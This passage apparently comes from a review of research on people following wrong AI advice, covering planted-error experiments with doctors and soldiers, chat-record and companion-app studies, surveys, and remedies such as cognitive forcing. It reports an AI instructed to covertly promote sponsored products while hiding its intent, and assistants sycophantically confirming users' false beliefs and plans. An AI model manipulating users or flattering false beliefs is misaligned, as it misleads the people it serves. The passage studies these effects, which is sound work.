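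The AI affirmed what people were planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The amounts it suggested averaged about £37, although the same model gave the whole £97 in all 20 tests in which the researchers simply asked it to decide. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted to the user's views. Trust in an AI may therefore change few decisions when the AI mostly goes along with the user. An agreeable assistant could still do harm by confirming a bad plan, but a donation task can't measure that harm because it has no wrong answer.

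Experiments that give an assistant a hidden goal are most relevant where a company has a reason to do the same. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them. When a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning were added, the share was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the instructions also told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share was 40.7%, and only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias.

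Choosing a sponsored book probably did most of these people little harm. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and people who had used a chatbot that promoted them were about as likely as other participants to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. A seller could use the same method to promote an overpriced or unsuitable product, and the buyer would suffer a real loss.

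## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public working outside their own field. Proposals to reserve some AI advice for qualified users assume that professionals would handle it better. The formula e × d × L > c gives some reason to expect this, because an expert should be more likely to find an error (higher d) and need less time to find it (lower c). But experts also make more correct decisions on their own, so there are more that wrong advice could overturn.

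People who are experts at a task don't necessarily understand AI, and vice versa. For example, a radiologist with 20 years' experience may know little about how AI systems fail.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

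In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI → false AI finding |
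|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

The most experienced readers were the least affected in both experiments, but they still read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were wrong.

The mammogram figures overstate the harm because they compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, not to unaided readings. With right suggestions, inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as very experienced ones, so the inexperienced group had probably gained more from the help. The aneurysm experiment included unaided readings, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings, apparently by three people, so one unusually careful expert could have accounted for much of the difference.

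In the time-pressure experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review of earlier medical studies in which doctors abandoned a correct initial judgment because of wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, a much lower rate than one might expect from the mammogram figures.

### Cancers that the AI missed

An AI can also mislead an expert by failing to mark something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The readers read 60 cases alone and the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had picked the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and marked something harmless in another 14.

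On the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. But on the AI's false alarms, the share of cases that readers correctly judged harmless rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

Checking a mark takes less effort than finding a missed cancer, which could explain the difference. A mark shows the reader where to look, and an expert can usually judge one spot quickly. To find a cancer the AI has missed, the reader has to search the whole image as if there were no AI. The AI also gave each mark a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that had worried them before.

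The eye tracking supports this explanation only weakly. Readers' fixations on the missed cancers fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, which seems too small a change to account for a 32-point drop. They may instead have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious once they had an AI, which would reduce both sensitivity and false alarms.

If effort explains these results, expertise protects people best when the AI points to something they can inspect. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm experiment had a marked spot to examine, and they ignored the false findings. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw only a category for the whole mammogram, and even the most experienced often followed it when it was wrong. No experiment has yet compared these two kinds of error across several levels of experience.

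### Doctors advised by language models

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis with reasons, which is harder to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

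The doctors who received flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases in which they appeared, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

Some of this loss may come from lacking good AI advice rather than from being harmed by bad advice, because no group worked without AI. Sánchez points out that the trial also had no comparison group of doctors who hadn't taken the 20-hour course. The course did not prevent these mistakes, but it may have made them less common.

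A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with 72 doctors trained in AI and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Even trained doctors could therefore benefit from outside help in deciding which advice to doubt. The overall score doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice rather than making better use of right advice.

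Doctors may also resist wrong advice in one part of a decision and follow it in another. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents (doctors in specialist training) categorised breast images and chose how to manage each patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the residents' categories did not become clearly less accurate, but their management decisions did. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. An experiment that tested only how doctors interpreted images would have missed most of this harm.

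*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals suggesting that wrong advice can leave professionals worse off than no advice. Wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review also cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI advice more often than their more qualified colleagues did.

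Medical training does not guarantee that doctors will benefit from good advice either. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, though they did not test this. Doctors who trust their own judgment will reject more of an AI's correct suggestions as well as more of its mistakes.

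### Identifying enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong and attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

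The participants in the earlier experiment were members of the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

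The researchers suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The army also selects its cadets, and the comparison group came from nine countries and took part three years earlier. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' greater skill at the task (they got 77% right in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the comparison group). The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing, but the description made little difference to the comparison group.

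Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases. This figure is probably too high. It is based on about as many cases as one would expect for all the AI advice given in the easier rounds, so it seems to include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

Cadets are students, and their results may not hold for officers with years of service.

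### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants that they were directing drone strikes and that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

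| | Experiment 1, laboratory, 135 people | Experiment 2, online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants had some reason to listen to the robot. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and they got no feedback on whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds. But the robot had said it could make mistakes, and it disagreed with them half the time.

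The first experiment used a university sample, and the second used a broader sample recruited online. Neither tested soldiers or police officers, and Holbrook and colleagues call for research on people with relevant expertise. Their results show that, at least in a simulation, laypeople still defer to a machine when they might kill innocent people.

People may be warier of AI advice when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military dilemmas, many participants wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following the AI blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives. But people's stated reasons are weak evidence of what influenced them, since someone swayed by an adviser can adopt its argument and believe it is their own.

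### Whether a little knowledge is the most dangerous

Horowitz and Kahn proposed that people who know a little about AI rely on it most, because they know enough to feel confident but too little to recognise its limits. They combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single score. Participants with the lowest score had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest score.

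This pattern fits the proposal, but it does not show that people in the middle were harmed most, because the percentages do not separate right advice from wrong. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also unreliable, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and found no clear relation between participants' AI background and whether they followed it. However, their analysis tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a peak among people with a moderate AI background.

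The medical experiments do not support the claim where it concerns knowledge of the task. Moderately experienced readers were less affected by wrong advice than inexperienced ones, though only slightly less on mammograms. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who were better at the task also switched their answers less often. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong later changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

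Beginners in a field therefore seem to be most at risk from wrong AI advice. No study has adequately tested whether people who know a little about AI are more at risk than people who know nothing about it. Such a test would need to measure responses to wrong advice separately from responses to correct advice, at every level of AI knowledge.

### What simulations leave out

Real AI systems are wrong much less often than the advice in these experiments. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong suggestions on 30% of the test mammograms. At that rate, the very experienced radiologists would be right about 71% of the time overall and the inexperienced ones about 62%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists reacted the same way, the figures would be about 80% and 77%. Expertise would then affect the total number of mistakes less, but it would matter just as much whenever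 the AI was wrong.

Radiologists might not react the same way, however. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Participants in a simulation also don't risk a lawsuit. Dratsch said in a Radiological Society of North America press release that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, so real doctors may be more careful. But liability can also lead them to follow the AI. Sánchez explains that a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information, just as one who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis. By September 2026, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

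Colleagues can catch a mistake that a doctor has accepted from an AI, as long as they have not relied on the same AI. But they can also give bad advice. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

Most experiments are shorter than a working day, so they also miss the effects of fatigue. Vigilance declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Tired doctors might check the AI less, but they would also make more mistakes without it.

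Trials in real clinics include all of these conditions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors did not adopt its content wholesale. However, the researchers planted no errors, so the result does not show what the doctors would have done with a bad assessment.

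MASAI, the largest such trial Sánchez describes, assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it). These would include any that radiologists missed because the AI had not marked them. The radiologists may still have overlooked some cancers because of the AI, as Taib and colleagues' readers did, but they found more with its help.

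## Evidence from outside the laboratory: follow-up studies, chat records, incidents and surveys

Experiments with planted errors can show what makes people follow bad advice, but not how often it harms them in ordinary life. Researchers have studied this by questioning people weeks after a chatbot advised them, analysing real conversations, collecting incident reports and running surveys. Their estimates of harm range from fewer than one conversation in 1,000 to almost one user in four, mainly because they count different things.

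### Two to three weeks after the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 people, broadly representative of British adults, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete suggestions or included personal information about the participant. A ninth group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the advice.

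Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving GPT-4o personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two changes made no clear difference. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice.

Most of the advice was sound, so the 75.6% is not an overreliance rate. The trial also did not record what participants intended to do before they got the advice, as the standard experiment does by asking for a first answer, so some may have done what they were going to do anyway. Participants reported their own behavior, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

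People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and 62% of those with the most severe problems followed the advice they received. Luettgau and colleagues consider this a safety concern. But high stakes are a reason to check advice, not necessarily to reject it, and the trial didn't measure whether people checked the advice before following it.

To protect participants, a small language model trained on experts' ratings screened every message from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o replaced any that looked harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one. These figures leave out any harmful messages that the filter missed. The experts also often disagreed about what was harmful, although the researchers discarded the least consistent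 ratings.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the personal advice reported larger improvements in well-being, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies, so motivated people may do better whatever the advice. About 6–8% of participants in every group got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, so this decline can't simply be blamed on the personal advice.

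The trial suggests that one conversation with a filtered chatbot does little lasting harm to typical adults. It provides much less evidence about people in crisis or the effects of months of heavy use.

### Handing decisions to Claude

Chat records include the crises and very long conversations that trials avoid. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

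They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, leave moral judgments to the AI or let it make personal decisions for them. They rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For personal decisions, a moderate rating meant the user regularly asked what to do about significant matters, and a severe rating meant the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life.

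AI models labelled the conversations to protect users' privacy. One version of Claude removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. In a test against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" would count as a match unless the human chose "none". The filtering step also wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations that should have received a moderate or severe rating on at least one measure.

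The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against their own values on the AI's guidance. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me".

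The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so. However, the event is so rare that even a few false alarms could inflate the figures. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if there were no real cases, although a conversation had to pass two earlier stages before the model checked for these signs.

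In the chat records, Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often, users proposed them and asked for confirmation, and Claude agreed. Most experiments miss this kind of influence. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. A company that relies on user ratings could therefore overlook the problem or make it worse.

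### Reliance on AI companions

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversation histories from 110 adults who used the AI companion services Character.AI or Replika. They define emotional overreliance as reliance on an AI for emotional support that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's independence. This differs from following wrong advice, although the two can overlap.

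Between three and five people read each history and labelled every user message for 14 behaviors related to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They kept a label only if most of them agreed on it. Their agreement before discussion was fairly good, with a median score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but many of the behaviors are harmless in themselves. The most common was treating the AI as a real companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy". Another was sharing details of one's private life. Behaviors closer to overreliance on advice were less common. Users treated the AI's personal advice as trustworthy in 22 histories (19%), and in 13 (11%) they let it settle emotionally important questions, such as whether their reaction to something was justified.

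The readers found harm linked to the AI in 12 histories (10.5%), mostly negative feelings or dependence. One man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it replied by asking his name, which left him feeling ignored and heartbroken. Another user found the conversations comforting but wrote that talking to the AI had made them realise how lonely they were. It is debatable whether the AI harmed that person.

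These percentages do not apply to companion users in general, because the histories came from volunteers. Of 303 people in the original survey, 167 agreed to share their conversations, and those with embarrassing or distressing conversations may have been less willing. The behaviors were also very unevenly distributed. Five histories contained 61% of all the messages with signs of emotional overreliance, so an average does not describe the heaviest users well.

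### Incidents and individual cases

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI. Ibrahim and colleagues defined overreliance as trusting an AI without adequate checking or supervision, and used three language models to classify 1,339 incidents by their titles and descriptions. All three models classified the same 147 incidents, or 11%, as involving overreliance.

One researcher then labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on 78. The researcher judged that about 30% of the incidents the models had labelled as overreliance did not qualify, and that the models had missed about 30% of those that did. The 11% is therefore a rough estimate, and it is a share of reported incidents, not of AI use. People are more likely to report dramatic failures than a bad purchase or an unnecessary argument.

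An individual incident can show how AI advice leads to harm, but the evidence about cause varies greatly between incidents. The lawyers' brief with invented citations is unusually clear because anyone could check whether the cited cases existed.

Causation is much harder to establish in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit that Nguyen and colleagues describe. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from offline activities. Attachment to a chatbot could cause someone to withdraw, but a person who is already withdrawing may also turn to a chatbot. The allegations do not establish which came first, although governments have passed laws after such cases.

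Even when harm follows a chatbot's advice, it can be hard to blame the advice. *Consumers turn to AI in UK's information vacuum* retells a BBC report about a man who was so confident in a chatbot's advice that he cancelled an appointment with Citizens Advice, a British charity. He later had a breakdown. That advice had included talking to Citizens Advice, so he relied on the chatbot too much while ignoring its most useful suggestion. He also had other mental health problems, and nobody can say how he would have fared without the chatbot.

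### Surveys of people who say AI harmed them

The claim that ChatGPT has harmed 10% of its users comes from a very small survey. For *How People Use & Trust ChatGPT in 2025*, Winston (2025) questioned 100 American adults, of whom 60 had followed ChatGPT's advice or used its information. Of these 60, 70% said the outcome was "helpful" and 10% (six people) said it was "harmful", which Winston defined as causing "problems or a bad result". Even if the sample were random, the true figure for harm could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%.

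Winston also reports that women were twice as likely as men to call the advice harmful (13.3% against 6.7%), but these percentages appear to represent only four women and two men. His employer, Express Legal Funding, gives money to people with pending injury claims and uses the article to promote its own guides as more reliable than ChatGPT. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), a review of the risks of chatbots, repeats the 10% figure without mentioning the sample size.

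A larger British survey produced a higher figure. According to Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 adults in July 2026 and asked the 837 who had turned to AI for advice whether a chatbot had "ever" given them wrong advice that "caused a real problem". 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% were unsure. Those who said yes represent 9.8% of all British adults, or about 5.4 million people.

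Among those who reported a real problem, 30% described embarrassment or upset, 25% a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship. So about 6% of people who had asked AI for advice said it had cost them money. A health scare could mean an injury or just a few hours of worry.

The word "ever" also makes a high figure more likely, since one bad experience in years of use is enough to count. Winston instead asked people for a single verdict on the advice. Neither survey established what people would have done without AI, or whether they blamed it for a decision that would have gone badly anyway. Uswitch, a price-comparison company, benefits from press coverage, but it published the exact question and the number of people who answered it.

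Surveys can also miss harm. In the Claude conversations, most users who had acted on a false belief still held it, so they would probably have answered "no" to Uswitch's question.

Canadian health surveys illustrate two further problems. Global News reports that people who followed health advice from AI were five times more likely to say that their health had suffered as a result. Seriously ill people may both seek more advice and react badly to treatment more often, so AI did not necessarily cause the whole difference. The finding also seems to have changed as it was repeated. In CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds* (2026), the president of the Canadian Medical Association describes a fivefold risk of "reporting self-harm" among people who follow advice from "online sources".

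The second problem is who is surveyed. McGill University's *Expert* (2026) cites a survey in which 97% of Canadian doctors said they had intervened after a patient followed false health information from the internet, including AI. Doctors see many patients, so the risk to each patient could still be low. If one patient in 500 had followed such information, a doctor with 2,000 patients would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one who had.

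### From follow rate to harm rate

The main figures are easier to compare alongside what they count:

| Source | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Wrong answers followed, out of those people asked for | 79.8% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | People who said they followed personal advice, most of it sound | 75.6% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | People who would have seen a potentially harmful message without the filter | 0.96% |
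| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which the user seemed to act on a false belief | 0.048% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Companion users' histories with signs of harm | 10.5% |
| Uswitch | Advice seekers who said wrong advice had ever caused a real problem | 23% |

A follow rate of 80% on planted errors does not mean that AI harms 80% of its users, or even 80% of those who receive wrong advice. The share of consultations that end in harm is roughly

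e × f × t × b

where e is the chance that the advice is wrong, f is the share of wrong advice that people accept, t is the share of accepted advice that they act on, and b is the share of those cases in which they would otherwise have decided better. Laboratory experiments measure f. They fix e in advance, and t is usually 100% because giving an answer is the only action available.

In Shaw and Nave's first study, about 27 of every 80 wrong answers that people accepted replaced a right answer, so b was about one third. The next table uses those values of f and b. The error rates in the last two rows are invented, and so is the assumption that people act on half of the advice they accept.

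| Assistant | e | f | t | b | Harmful decisions per 10,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with half the answers wrong | 50% | 80% | 100% | 1/3 | about 1,330 |
| Assistant that is wrong 5% of the time | 5% | 80% | 50% | 1/3 | about 67 |
| Assistant that is wrong 1% of the time | 1% | 80% | 50% | 1/3 | about 13 |

The rate of harm is 100 times lower in the last row than in the first, although people are equally willing to accept wrong advice in all three. Halving the follow rate would still halve the harm in every row.

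Nobody has a good general estimate of e, which depends on the model and the question. *Can you trust AI?* (Laughlin) describes a test in which the British consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for a tax-free savings account. ChatGPT didn't notice that the real limit was £20,000 and gave advice that could have broken the tax rules. Such a test reveals a weakness, but it cannot show how often users get bad advice, because most don't put a false figure in their question.

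The low rates in chat records and the high rates in surveys don't necessarily conflict, because the chat rates are per conversation and the surveys cover everything a person has ever asked. Adding the two rates for Claude gives 0.066% of conversations, assuming no overlap. If everyone faced that risk in each conversation, 23% of people would have had at least one such experience after 400 conversations. The match with Uswitch's figure is a coincidence, since the two sources count different kinds of harm.

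The risk varies from person to person. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations were more likely to show signs of actual harm when the user seemed vulnerable, was attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. If the people who receive the worst advice are also the most willing to follow it, multiplying the average harmfulness of advice by the average willingness to follow it underestimates the harm.

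Suppose 5% of users get bad advice in 10% of their conversations and follow it 90% of the time, while everyone else gets it in 0.5% of theirs and follows it 40% of the time. If all users have equally many conversations, people follow bad advice in about 0.64% of them. Multiplying the average rate of getting bad advice by the average rate of following it would give only 0.41%. The small group accounts for about 70% of the cases, so protecting only those users would prevent most of the harm, if someone could identify them.

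## Trials of remedies that keep access open

Changing the advice, the interface or how users prepare can reduce harm without identifying the people most at risk or restricting anyone's access. A good remedy of this kind makes people much less likely to follow wrong advice, without making them reject much correct advice or requiring much time and patience.

### What a remedy has to achieve

As with explanations, the effect of a remedy on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, a remedy lowers the follow rate on wrong advice from 60% to 40% and on right advice from 90% to 85%. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points. If the AI is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls by 3.75 points, because the remedy leads people to reject right advice far more often than wrong advice. The remedy would then be worthwhile only if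 following wrong advice did at least 4.75 times as much damage as rejecting right advice. Many experiments use an AI that is wrong on a quarter to a half of the questions, so a remedy that works in those experiments may do more harm than good with an AI that is right more often.

Accuracy can also improve while overreliance gets worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people with the most detailed interface were about five points more accurate than those with the plainest one, but they also followed more of the wrong advice (64.6% against 56.2%). In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), citations made doctors who had been wrong more likely to adopt right advice (77% with citations against 34% without), but made doctors who had been right much less likely to resist wrong advice (35% against 92%).

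### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts the habit of accepting advice automatically. Suppose a nurse uses an AI to decide which patients need urgent care. The screen first shows only a patient's symptoms, and the nurse records a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. If the two differ, the nurse has to choose between them. Other versions show the advice only on request, or make the user wait before accepting it.

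The main attraction of accepting AI advice unchecked is avoiding work. Asking users for their own answer before they see the AI's removes that attraction, because they have already done the work. But it doesn't make the AI's errors easier to recognise, so it should help most with tasks that people can solve themselves.

The idea of cognitive forcing comes from medicine and aviation, where it takes the form of checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions (cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 2026). Their designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

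Later results are mixed. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, people under time pressure followed less bad advice when they answered before seeing it, but they took longer over each puzzle. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, particularly among people who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites an experiment in which people who saw only part of the AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and people who saw the complete solution relied on them even less.

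Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing on longer work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

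People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from the group with no exercise or the group with both. The results therefore support the abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" only in comparison with the "what if" questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so user preference is a poor basis for choosing a design.

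In an additional analysis that adjusts for differences between participants, people who looked for assumptions did worse than those with no exercise. But the tasks with planted errors also appear easier in that analysis, although the raw results show they were harder. The researchers may have accidentally reversed the outcome. If so, the analysis would support the exercise.

*AI Watchdog* reports no known test of cognitive forcing against an AI that manipulates people over a long conversation. The experiments by Jones and colleagues give little reason for optimism, because all participants answered first and the AI still changed many of their minds.

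### Adapting to how much the user trusts the AI

Extra friction wastes time when the user is already sceptical. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) therefore tested changing the advice according to how much each user trusted the AI at that moment.

Participants answered 30 questions each. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own. After learning whether they and the AI had been right, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants were members of the public answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing invented patients.

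Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in the AI was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then gave some participants an explanation supporting the AI's answer whenever their trust fell below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong whenever their trust rose above 8. They simulated the AI in most of the experiments, but in the last one, 60 people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta. The figures cover only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

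| | Same advice throughout | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final accuracy at high or low trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Showing the same kind of explanation on every question was less effective. With an overconfident AI, people who always saw reasons for doubt did worse when their trust was high than people who never saw any. They may have stopped reading the reasons closely.

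A mandatory ten-second wait after seeing the advice also helped people with high trust make better use of it. Showing people with low trust an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds did not help, which suggests that time to consider the advice matters more than the appearance of effort by the AI.

These results are promising but uncertain, because each group had only 20 or 30 people. The adapted advice could also change how often people reported high or low trust, so the moments compared in the table may have differed in difficulty. High trust is also not always a mistake. If the AI is much better than the user, giving the user reasons to doubt it could do harm.

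The method would also be hard to apply outside the laboratory, because ordinary users don't rate their trust after every answer or immediately learn who was right. The researchers tried to estimate trust from how the interaction had gone. Their best estimate correlated only moderately with the trust people reported (r = 0.51), and none of their methods detected high or low trust well.

### An assistant that sometimes declines to answer

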